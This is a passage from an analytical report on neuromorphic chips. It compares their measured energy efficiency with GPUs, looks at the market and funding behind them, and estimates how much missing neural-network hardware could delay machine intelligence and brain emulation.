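| Nvidia H100 | 814 mm² | 700 W | 3,958 trillion | 5.7 trillion |

At 2.26 watts per chip, Hala Point needs about 2,600 watts. HERMES is a research chip. It stores each weight as the resistance of a small piece of material and adds currents on a shared wire, much as Intel's ETANN did in 1989. Its main problem is still variation between these memory cells.

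By these figures, Loihi 2 is only 2.7 times as efficient as the H100, and matching one H100 would take 117 Loihi 2 chips, with about 4.5 times as much silicon in total. The figures are peak rates, which manufacturers calculate in different ways and real programs rarely reach.

### What happens on real tasks

Pierro and colleagues, most of whom worked at Intel, tested Loihi 2 on removing background noise from speech. The sound arrived in frames 8 milliseconds apart. They compared Loihi 2 with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU computer for devices such as robots. The Loihi 2 network was a large one from which they had removed 90% of the weights, and the Jetson ran a smaller, complete network that cleaned up speech about equally well. (Converting the first network to whole numbers and moving it to the chip then cost some sound quality.)

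The table gives the energy per frame in microjoules. The advantage depends enormously on how the two chips run.

| Conditions | Loihi 2 | Jetson | Lower energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, one frame at a time | 13 | 15,724 | Loihi 2, 1,200-fold |
| Non-stop, Jetson takes 10 frames at once | 13 | 1,936 | Loihi 2, 149-fold |
| A new frame every 8 ms, one at a time | 1,128 | 36,528 | Loihi 2, 32-fold |
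| A new frame every 8 ms, Jetson takes 10 at once | 1,128 | 3,720 | Loihi 2, 3-fold |
| Stored recordings, Jetson takes 256 at once | 50 | 1.6 | Jetson, 32-fold |

The paper's abstract gives the 149-fold figure, but nobody speaks fast enough to keep Loihi 2 busy. It finishes a frame in 0.076 milliseconds and then waits for the next one. Its average power is:

average power = static power + (computing time / 8 ms) × dynamic power

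A chip uses static power even when idle, and computing adds dynamic power. At the pace of real speech, Loihi 2 uses about 99% of its energy while waiting. For a phone call, the 3-fold figure understates Loihi 2's advantage over the Jetson, because waiting for ten frames takes 80 milliseconds and the accepted limit on total delay is 40. The 32-fold figure is therefore the best estimate for live speech, although the Jetson used 32-bit arithmetic and a better program might have narrowed the gap.

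Static power mattered just as much in *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (Nesbit, Vergara and colleagues, 2026), a Los Alamos National Laboratory study that used Loihi 2 to detect faults in a toy car from its sound. The network learned to reproduce the sound of a healthy car and flagged any sound it reproduced badly. In clean recordings, a faulty car scored worse than a healthy one 99.6% of the time. In noisy recordings this fell to between 65% and 80%, still better than the standard comparison program.

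Loihi 2 used 126 times less dynamic energy than a Tesla V100S, an older server GPU, running the same network, but about half as much total energy. A monitor that checks one machine every second would be idle nearly all the time, and when idle the Loihi 2 board uses 16 watts and the GPU, by the paper's figures, about 26. But the board had 16 chips, and the network probably needed just one. Nesbit and colleagues estimate that a one-chip version would idle at 1.78 watts, 14 times less than the GPU, but they have not yet measured this.

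Other experiments from 2026 follow the same pattern:

- **Drone navigation.** A spiking network on Kapoho Bay, a small device with Intel's first Loihi chips, used 25 times less energy per decision than an ordinary network on an RTX 4090 gaming card, according to *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation* (2026). Compared with a Jetson Orin NX in its power-saving mode, the advantage was 3.7-fold.
- **Brain stimulation.** *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) reports that SynSense's Xylo chip drew 0.52 milliwatts and a Jetson 5.7 watts. Xylo took about 390 times as long, so it saved 28-fold on energy. The Jetson figure covers a complete computer module, and the Xylo figure a single chip.
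- **Describing images with few active units.** Loihi 2 used less dynamic energy than a GPU in *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026), but the GPU was often much faster.
- **Generating movements.** In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), moving data on and off a SpiNNaker2 chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as the same job on a CPU or GPU.

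Neuromorphic chips save energy on small tasks that handle one input at a time, but a customer cannot easily tell how much. In *NeuroBench*, Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues (2023), including contributors from Intel and SpiNNcloud, proposed a common way to test neuromorphic algorithms and complete systems. Two years later, Kudithipudi and colleagues still found no agreement on what to measure. The 2026 experiments compare different chips on different tasks, and they don't all count static power or the energy used to move data. Few include a small conventional chip for sensors and phones, which is the alternative a device maker would actually consider.

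### Why language models are a harder case

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Zhu and colleagues adapted a language model for the chip. Apart from a scaling factor, the model's weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so it can add and subtract instead of multiplying, and it keeps a running memory like a recurrent network. They estimate that Loihi 2 would generate 41.5 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, using 405 millijoules for each. A Jetson running a transformer of similar size generated about 15 a second, using 719 millijoules or more for each.

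The Loihi 2 numbers are preliminary, and the model was not very good. It averaged 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for a transformer with 35% more weights, although Abreu and colleagues think better training would explain much of the difference. They also report that Loihi 2 was three times as fast as an H100 running the same model. But the H100 produced only about 13 tokens per second, and its memory is fast enough to read all 370 million weights over 4,000 times per second, so a better program would have made it much faster.

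The model also served only one user, and data centres serve many at once. Like the TPU, a GPU can then spread the cost of fetching each weight over a whole batch of requests:

energy per request = cost of fetching / requests served together + cost of arithmetic

Suppose that fetching a weight takes 100 units of energy and using it takes 1, while a neuromorphic chip uses 3 units per request because its weights are close by. A GPU handling one request uses 101 units. If it fetches the weight once for a whole batch, it uses 3 units per request with 50 requests and about 1.4 with 256. This is why the Jetson used less energy per recording when it processed 256 recordings at once.

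Large models are also hard to fit on brain-like chips. Loihi 2 keeps its weights in a fast type of memory that takes up a lot of silicon, and Hala Point, a machine built from Loihi 2 chips, has room for 128 billion connections. A model with a trillion weights would need eight such machines, which would draw about 20 kilowatts in total. Thirteen H100s could hold the same model at one byte per weight and would draw about 9 kilowatts.

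Brain-like chips may also be able to skip less of the work in large models. When Pierro and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from their speech network, they had to make it larger to keep its quality, so it did half as many operations as the complete network instead of a tenth. The remaining units also became active more often. Katti and colleagues think data centres are unlikely to install neuromorphic chips beside Nvidia's GPUs soon, and that the chips suit robots and battery-powered sensors better.

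### Training, software and the missing first use

Spiking networks used to be very hard to train. Backpropagation calculates how the output would change if a weight changed slightly. If a spiking unit's total input is 0.8 and its threshold is 1, raising a weight by 0.01 leaves the output unchanged, so the calculation doesn't show whether the adjustment helped. *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* still lists this as a challenge. Researchers now get around it by treating the output, during training only, as if it rose smoothly near the threshold. *A highly energy-efficient multi-core neuromorphic architecture for training deep spiking neural networks* credits this method with bringing deep spiking networks close to the performance of ordinary ones.

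Training is a smaller obstacle than it was. Developers usually train a network on GPUs and then move it to the neuromorphic chip, so customers of neuromorphic companies still have to buy or rent a competitor's GPUs.

Software is still a serious obstacle. Kudithipudi and colleagues describe chips so different that a program written for one seldom runs on another. Developers often have to understand the details of the hardware, and a handful of researchers maintain many of the tools. Companies that want to run a network on thousands of machines have no equivalent of the software they use with GPUs.

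A large first customer could pay to fix this, as Google did for the TPU, but nobody has found a use that needs neuromorphic chips. Katti and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper by Dylan Muir and Sadique Sheik, list the decisions a company must make to bring a chip to market: whether to use analog or digital signals, where to put the memory, whether the chip should learn by itself, and which application to aim for. On applications, one participant in a 2019 discussion, *Building brain-inspired computing*, wanted the field to give up on general-purpose machines and optimise chips for a specific job. An earlier paper, *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, also argued that neuromorphic engineers needed ordinary commercial markets to drive progress, as those markets had for digital processors.

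Kudithipudi and colleagues compare neuromorphic computing with quantum computing, which has attracted billions of dollars although its machines are also immature. Mathematicians have shown that a quantum computer could factor large numbers faster than any known conventional method, which matters for breaking codes. Neuromorphic companies have no comparable result to show investors. They can cite the brain's efficiency, but that doesn't prove that a chip with spikes will be similarly efficient.

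Conventional chips also keep improving. Katti and colleagues note that the energy efficiency of computing has historically doubled every 1.57 years. At that rate, a neuromorphic chip's 3-fold advantage in efficiency would last two and a half years, about as long as it takes to develop a chip, and a 32-fold advantage would last almost eight. They add that this progress is slowing, which would give neuromorphic companies more time.

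Lock-in explains only part of the weak demand. Data centres have a lot of software written for GPUs, but a company designing a new battery-powered sensor may have hardly any. If neuromorphic chips also sell poorly to such companies, the more likely reason is that the energy saving is too small or too uncertain to justify learning unfamiliar tools.

### Who is paying for the chips?

SpiNNcloud renamed itself Sparxity in October 2026 to reflect a new focus. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M*, reports that the company has made more than 70,000 chips across three designs and has over 30 customers. Its revenue quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, though the article gives no figures. In October it installed a system worth several million dollars at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany.

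Sparxity now wants to run AI models that use only a small part of their network for each task, with chips that skip the rest. It aims to answer requests up to 44 times faster on very sparse models. The company says its current systems use 18 times less energy for some machine-learning work, though an independent test would make that claim more convincing. The change of direction is sensible because it keeps the most useful property of a spiking chip and applies it to models that customers already want. It also makes Sparxity look more like a maker of AI accelerators.

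Unconventional AI, a Californian start-up, raised $475 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.5 billion. As Nellis reported for Reuters in October 2026, it aims to make AI chips 1,000 times more energy-efficient than current ones. Its founder, Naveen Rao, wants simple physical elements to influence each other until they settle on a result, instead of following a program step by step. He originally expected a product to take five years. The company has made one test chip and almost finished a second. In October it agreed to buy the Israeli chip company NeuReality for an undisclosed sum. The purchase will add about 40 people with experience of finished products.

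Unconventional AI has not shown that any chip can achieve its goal of a 1,000-fold saving. But its funding weakens the claim that sales must pay for research on neural hardware. Investors gave the company $475 million before it had a product, though they will eventually expect it to have customers. At Thompson and Spanuth's prices, that sum would pay for between six and sixteen chip designs.

### Could expensive electricity create the demand?

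Electricity is a smaller part of the cost of AI than the size of data centres suggests. An H100 at full power uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $613 at ten cents each. If the GPU costs $30,000 and lasts four years, a rival chip that used no electricity would save its owner about $2,450, or 8% of the price. If electricity became three times as expensive, the saving would rise to about a quarter of the price, before counting cooling, but few companies would rewrite their software to save that much.

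A shortage of power would do more to create demand for neuromorphic chips than a high power price would. If a company cannot get more than 100 megawatts for a site and has more customers than it can serve, a chip that does three times as much work per watt could triple its sales. The company might then accept unfamiliar software and pay for extra silicon. But the chip would need that advantage when running large models for many simultaneous users, which is where neuromorphic chips are weakest.

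Saving power is most valuable in devices that run on small batteries. A one-watt-hour battery would run the Jetson from the brain-stimulation experiment for about ten minutes and the Xylo chip for about 80 days. Delbruck expects to see neuromorphic principles in mass-produced phones, wearable devices and robots within a few years. These markets are large enough to fund new designs, but their suppliers already make efficient conventional chips. They can adopt the same principles, such as skipping operations on zeros and keeping memory close to the arithmetic, without using spikes.

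## Could the chip market delay machine intelligence, and by how much?

Brain-like chips may never find a large market. That would delay machine intelligence only if machine intelligence needs neural-network hardware or would come much sooner with it, which is the first premise of the argument for delay.

### Does intelligence need special chips?

Machine intelligence does not strictly need neural-network hardware if brain activity is computable, because a sequential processor with enough time and memory could run a brain-like program. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, base this on the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that one general-purpose computer can imitate any other. They add that something possible in principle may not be feasible in practice.

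In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ simplified neurons with 10¹⁵ connections on a cluster of 27 PC processors. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that storing the connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the program had to regenerate the wiring at every time step. One second of simulated activity took about 50 days. The wiring was random, so the simulation was not a mind, but a correctly wired model of the same kind would have run no faster. Simulating a year of its thinking would have taken about 4 million years.

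The chips on sale therefore affect when machine intelligence becomes fast and cheap enough to be useful. Estimating that date requires some idea of how much computation intelligence takes.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Carlsmith, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computing in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and so on) per second. His preferred method counts the signals that pass between nerve cells:

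1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each one receives a spike somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second altogether.
3. Reproducing the effect of one spike takes 1 to 100 operations.

One estimate of the computing power needed to do what the brain does is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software.

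Another method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, but he gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

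He warns that these are rough calculations and that his choice of experts may have favoured low numbers. He also points out that it is easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary, because a program could do the brain's work more efficiently.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second mentioned earlier is for 8-bit numbers when the chip can skip many zeros. The table uses a price of $30,000 per chip.

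| Carlsmith's estimate | FLOP/s | H100s needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 10¹³ | a hundredth of one | $300 |
| More likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 | $30,000 |
| High end of the range | 10¹⁷ | 100 | $3 million |
| Less than a 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 1 million | $30 billion |

Even $30 billion is less than a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. If only operations per second mattered, the chip market would already have supplied enough of them for a great many brains.

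### Why the same speed does not give the same ability

A computer also needs the right program, and finding one by training takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Suppose a brain-sized network performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training it takes a billion times as many operations as running it for one second, or 10²⁴. A single H100 at full speed would take 32 years to train it. Ten thousand would take 28 hours but cost $300 million. The price of chips therefore matters more for creating an intelligent program than for running it.

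Memory is a separate constraint. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's simpler brain models treats groups of neurons as units and has 10¹³ connections, each updated 100 times a second. At one operation per update, running it takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which one H100 can provide. But each connection takes up 5 bytes, so the model needs 50 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 0.08 terabytes, so storing the model takes 625 chips.

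Moving the data is harder still. Reading 50 terabytes 100 times a second requires 5,000 terabytes a second, and an H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. The model therefore needs around 1,500 H100s, at a cost of $45 million, to do arithmetic that one of them could handle. This is the von Neumann bottleneck again, and it is the best argument for a different kind of chip. Adam Marblestone, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, made the same point. The brain keeps long-term memory and computing in the same place, and separating them puts a conventional computer at a major disadvantage.

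Naveen Rao's company, Unconventional AI, also wants to abandon the conventional chip design, to save energy. These are good reasons to expect better chips to make machine intelligence cheaper, but they do not show that it is impossible without them. AI systems on ordinary accelerators already do skilled work with far fewer connections than Sandberg and Bostrom's model of the brain. In the KernelGenBench tests of 2026, for example, Claude Code wrote most of the low-level programs correctly. Even an AI model with a trillion weights, which fit in thirteen H100s, has only a tenth as many connections as the brain model, and a data centre can serve many requests each time it fetches the weights.

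### Emulating a particular brain

Brain emulation depends more on suitable hardware because its designers cannot choose a structure that suits the chip. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have to contain whatever trace the memory left in the writer's brain, so it has to reproduce the brain's wiring and dynamics, even where they run badly on a GPU.

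The severity of the problem depends on the level of detail at which the brain is emulated. The table shows how many H100s would meet Sandberg and Bostrom's requirements for a human brain, with separate counts for arithmetic and memory.

| What the model includes | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | H100s for the arithmetic | H100s for the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of cells | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 1 | 625 |
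| Individual spikes | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Electrical state of the cell membrane | 10²² | 10,000 | 10 million | 125,000 |
| Chemistry inside the cell | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 10 billion | 12.5 million |

Memory is the main obstacle for the two simpler models, and arithmetic is for the two more detailed ones. A chip that keeps memory next to its computing units would therefore help most if simulating spikes is enough for emulation. If emulation requires simulating the chemistry of every cell, such a chip would still not provide enough arithmetic capacity.

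More recent estimates are lower. A web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement for a human brain at about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes. Meeting that requirement would take 10,000 H100s for the arithmetic and 12,500 to 37,500 for the memory. The more complex of the report's two models includes the electrical state of the cell membrane but divides each neuron into only five parts. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ parts in total, or roughly 10,000 per neuron, which explains most of the difference. Nobody knows which number of parts is closer to what an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues also left out long-term learning, so their emulated person could not form new memories.

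A team led by Lu reportedly used 14,000 GPUs for a human-scale model in 2024. Moving data was a greater difficulty than arithmetic for such large simulations. Peak computing speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, but memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips only 1.4-fold. Over ten years, these rates multiply computing speed by about 243, memory bandwidth by about 10 and connection speed by about 5.

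One remedy is to change the program so that it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, as neuromorphic chips do. A simulation normally updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second, although a neuron may fire only once in that second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the event-driven approach can cut the computing needed by a few orders of magnitude. The saving shrinks if neurons fire often, and detailed models of the cell membrane need constant updates anyway. Some GPU software can already run event-driven simulations, so emulation could gain part of the benefit of a neuromorphic chip without waiting for anyone to build one.

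Neuromorphic machines are still far from storing 10¹⁵ connections each. Storing that many would take about 7,800 of Intel's Hala Point machines, which would draw about 20 megawatts in total, compared with 70 megawatts for the 100,000 H100s in the table.

Sandberg and Bostrom understood that the market might not provide better emulation hardware. They wrote that dedicated chips would be costly to develop unless they had other uses, and thought this was why interest in neural-network chips had peaked in the early 1990s. They also worried that makers of consumer computers might give up processing power to save electricity. But they noticed that scientists were already running their programs on chips designed for computer games, and thought emulation might benefit from an unrelated market in the same way.

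### How many years could missing hardware cost?

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a plausible size for the benefit of special hardware. They cite a 2008 study of climate modelling, which found that customised versions of cheap embedded processors could cut the cost of a supercomputer 24- to 34-fold. Suppose that good neural-network hardware would likewise do 30 times as much work for the money, but nobody builds it because there are no buyers. Ordinary chips then have to improve 30-fold to make up for it. By the catch-up formula, now with a doubling time instead of an annual rate, this takes:

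delay = doubling time × log₂(missing gain)

A factor of 30 is about 4.9 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 30). If the price-performance of ordinary chips (the computing they provide per dollar) doubles every two years, the delay is 4.9 × 2, or about 10 years.

| Missing gain | Doubling every 1.5 years | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 10-fold | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |
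| 30-fold | 7 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 100-fold | 10 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 1,000-fold | 15 years | 20 years | 30 years |

The gain in the first row is close to Loihi 2's advantage over the H100 in peak efficiency, and the gain in the last row is the one Kurzweil claimed for neural computers in 1992. Multiplying the gain by ten adds only five to ten years, so a large error in the gain changes the date fairly little.

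These figures assume that the special chip would improve at the same rate as ordinary ones. If it improved faster, the delay would be longer. Suppose that machine intelligence requires ten more doublings, which would take ordinary chips 20 years. A special chip that starts 30-fold ahead needs 5.1 doublings. If it doubles every 18 months, it gets there in 7.6 years, so not having it delays machine intelligence by 12.4 years instead of 10.

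The delay also depends on which hardware resource limits the program. At the growth rates that Zanichelli and colleagues report, computing speed takes about 6 years to improve 30-fold, memory bandwidth takes 14 and the connections between chips take 20. Ordinary hardware could therefore take much longer to become fast enough for an emulation that spends most of its time moving data than for a program that mainly does arithmetic.

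### When something else is late

Machine intelligence needs methods and data as well as chips, and it cannot arrive before the last of them. If special chips would be good enough in 2020 and ordinary ones in 2030, the market's failure to supply special chips costs at most ten years. The actual delay depends on when everything else is ready:

| Methods and data ready | Arrival with special chips | Arrival without them | Delay |
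|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2020 | 2030 | 10 years |
| 2027 | 2027 | 2030 | 3 years |
| 2032 | 2032 | 2032 | none |

Hardware limits have delayed some neural-network advances much longer than others. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues used ordinary backpropagation to read handwritten digits from a collection of images that researchers had been using since the late 1990s. With enough fast hardware, researchers might have had the result about twelve years earlier. Better chips could have brought AlexNet forward by only about three years, because its training photographs came from ImageNet, which first appeared in 2009.

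This calculation assumes that hardware doesn't affect when methods are discovered, but researchers discover methods by running experiments on that hardware. If slow chips had postponed the methods in the middle row from 2027 to 2031, the delay would be four years instead of three. An earlier success with handwriting might also have persuaded someone to collect the photographs sooner. The table therefore understates the delay wherever better chips would have helped people find the right methods.

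Data are the clearest obstacle to brain emulation. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain to map all its connections would cost $200 million to $300 million. Checking the computer's tracing of the nerve cells by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The hardware would cost far less. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In theory, about 25 H100s would be enough, and they would cost $750,000.

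A 30-fold better chip would do little to shorten the "few decades" that the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* expects human brain emulation to take. Mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion at roughly $100 per neuron, the cost in recent work on young zebrafish. That is down from about $16,500 per neuron for the first complete map of a worm's nervous system. A map also leaves out much of the data a model needs, such as how strongly each cell responds, and nobody can yet record every neuron in a living mammal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

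### Can money make up for worse chips?

A project that lacks a 30-fold better chip can buy 30 times as many ordinary ones, provided that the work divides well among them. More generally, spending more brings the date forward by:

years gained = doubling time × log₂(increase in spending)

Sandberg and Bostrom applied this idea to brain emulation. They estimated that raising the hardware budget from $1 million to $1 billion would make the necessary processing power available 11 or 19 years sooner, depending on the price trend. Price-performance improved tenfold every 3.7 years in their supercomputer trend and every 6.4 years in their trend for ordinary computers, and multiplying the budget by a thousand is equivalent to three such improvements.

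A model with individual spikes needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. By the faster trend, a billion-dollar project would have reached this in 2008, and by the slower one in 2023. Carlsmith reports that Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, whose six-year development programme cost about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. The American supercomputer El Capitan reached 1.7 × 10¹⁸ in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the usual cost of such machines at $600 million. The slower trend was therefore about right. AI accelerators did better, since a thousand H100s provide 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for about $30 million, but only with 16-bit numbers.

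More funding helps only up to a point, because a larger cluster uses a greater share of its time to send data between chips. This is a serious problem for emulation because chip-to-chip connections have improved so slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn that funding can scale up computers and scanners much more easily than it can fill gaps in neuroscience.

The other difficulty is that extra funding was hardest to get when it would have prevented the most delay. In 1990, when neural networks could do little, few people would have spent 30 times as much to make up for unsuitable chips. By 2026, companies were spending enormous sums, but they could also buy suitable chips.

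### How forecasting models treat demand

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, made spending an explicit part of her 2020 forecast. Her model starts from estimates, some based on the brain, of how much computing it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. It then asks when somebody could afford that much:

affordable training = spending on one training run × computing per dollar × efficiency of the software

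Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that computing per dollar would double about every two and a half years.

The effects of spending and price multiply, so their growth rates add. With half a doubling a year from spending and 0.4 from cheaper computing, the amount of training computation developers can afford grows by 0.9 doublings a year. A 30-fold gain is about 4.9 doublings, so losing it would cause a delay of 4.9 / 0.9, or about 5 and a half years. Better software would shorten this delay. Once spending reaches its ceiling, growth comes only from cheaper computing, and the same loss would cause a delay of 4.9 / 0.4, or about 12 years. A chip market that neglected neural networks would therefore delay AI for longer if spending had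 stopped growing.

In Cotra's model, the price of computing falls on a fixed schedule, regardless of demand for chips. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy is closer to the argument of this report, because in it, chips improve in response to research investment. As AI becomes more profitable, companies spend more on chip design, and AI systems gradually take over some of the design work.

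In a simplified model, computing per dollar doubles five times whenever the total amount of chip research ever done doubles. If research spending grows by 10% a year for a long time, the total grows at the same rate and doubles every 7.3 years, so computing per dollar doubles about every year and a half. If spending grows by 20% a year, computing per dollar doubles about every nine months. If spending stops growing, the total takes longer and longer to double, so progress slows even though companies spend as much as before.

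On the same assumption, a kind of chip that has received half the research it could have is behind by five doublings, or a factor of 32. That is close to the 30-fold gain in the delay calculation. But research on ordinary chips also helps neural chips, for example through better factories, so the real gap should be smaller.

Both models treat computing as one good with one price, so they don't represent competition between different kinds of chip. They would give the same result whether the market bought only sequential processors or bought accelerators, as long as computing per dollar followed the same path. A forecaster who expects the market to neglect neural-network hardware has to add that effect separately.

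### What computing has cost since 2015

Recent prices give a rough idea of the effect. In 2015, Grace estimated that computing hardware cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s. The table compares this with Carlsmith's figures for Nvidia's V100 and with the H100.

| Hardware | Cost per billion FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Grace's estimate, 2015 | $3.00 |
| V100, released in 2017 | $0.10 |
| H100, released in 2022 | $0.03 |

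The cost fell 30-fold between the first two rows, but much of the drop came from the V100's neural-network circuits (Tensor Cores), which work with 16-bit numbers. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the V100 reaches only about 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, at a cost of $0.67 per billion FLOP/s. The Tensor Cores therefore account for a factor of about seven, and better general hardware for a factor of four to five.

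Nvidia would have had little reason to add those circuits if nobody had wanted GPUs for neural networks. At one doubling every two years, a sevenfold gain takes between five and six years. This is a better guide to the effect of missing demand than the 30-fold figure from climate modelling, because it comes from real neural-network hardware. But it covers only one improvement, and peak speeds exaggerate the benefit for programs that spend much of their time waiting for memory.

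From the V100 to the H100, the cost of computation fell only a little over 3-fold in five years, so computing per dollar doubled about every 2.9 years, slightly slower than Cotra assumed. Demand funds better chips, but it also lets Nvidia charge more for them, so customers do not get the full benefit of the engineering at once.

Spending has grown much faster than computing per dollar. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, whereas Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years. The two figures measure different things, but higher spending has clearly increased the computing available for AI more than lower prices have. If both trends continued, with spending doubling every year and computing per dollar doubling every 2.9 years, losing a 30-fold gain would cause a delay of about three and a half years.

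### Could neglected hardware cause a sudden jump?

If the market neglects a good kind of chip, the improvement it offers remains available to whoever builds it first. Forecasters call this unused capacity a hardware overhang. If specialized chips are 30 times better and take two and a half years to design, the first company to make them gets almost five doublings in that time, or about one every six months. Ordinary improvement would have taken ten years to get that far, so other companies and governments have much less time to react.

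Google's first TPU ran neural networks 15 times as fast as a GPU. This made Google's services cheaper to operate but produced no leap in what AI could do, partly because the chip could not train networks.

New hardware also tends to arrive more gradually than the simple calculation suggests. The first version is often disappointing, as the Ni1000 was for Nestor and Intel. Programmers need time to learn to use it, and factories need time to make it in large numbers. Investors may notice the opportunity early, too, as they did with Unconventional AI.

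If Unconventional AI achieved its 1,000-fold energy saving, customers who were short of power could do far more computing. Other customers would not see a large jump in computing, because electricity is too small a part of their costs. The overhang in neural-network hardware was probably larger in the early 1990s than in 2026, when several of the world's richest companies are competing to design accelerators.

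For brain emulation, a jump is more likely if the chips are ready long before the data. Sandberg and Bostrom expect funding that arrives after the basic problems are solved to go into scaling up small demonstrations. Suppose the hardware for one emulation costs $1 billion today, and the first complete human brain data become available in 20 years. If the price of the hardware halves every two years, $1 billion will then buy enough to run about 1,000 copies of the first emulated person. If the price falls only 1.6-fold every two years, matching the growth in memory bandwidth, $1 billion will buy enough for about 110. Slow progress in suitable chips would therefore make the jump smaller, unless someone introduced a much better emulation chip around the time the data arrived.
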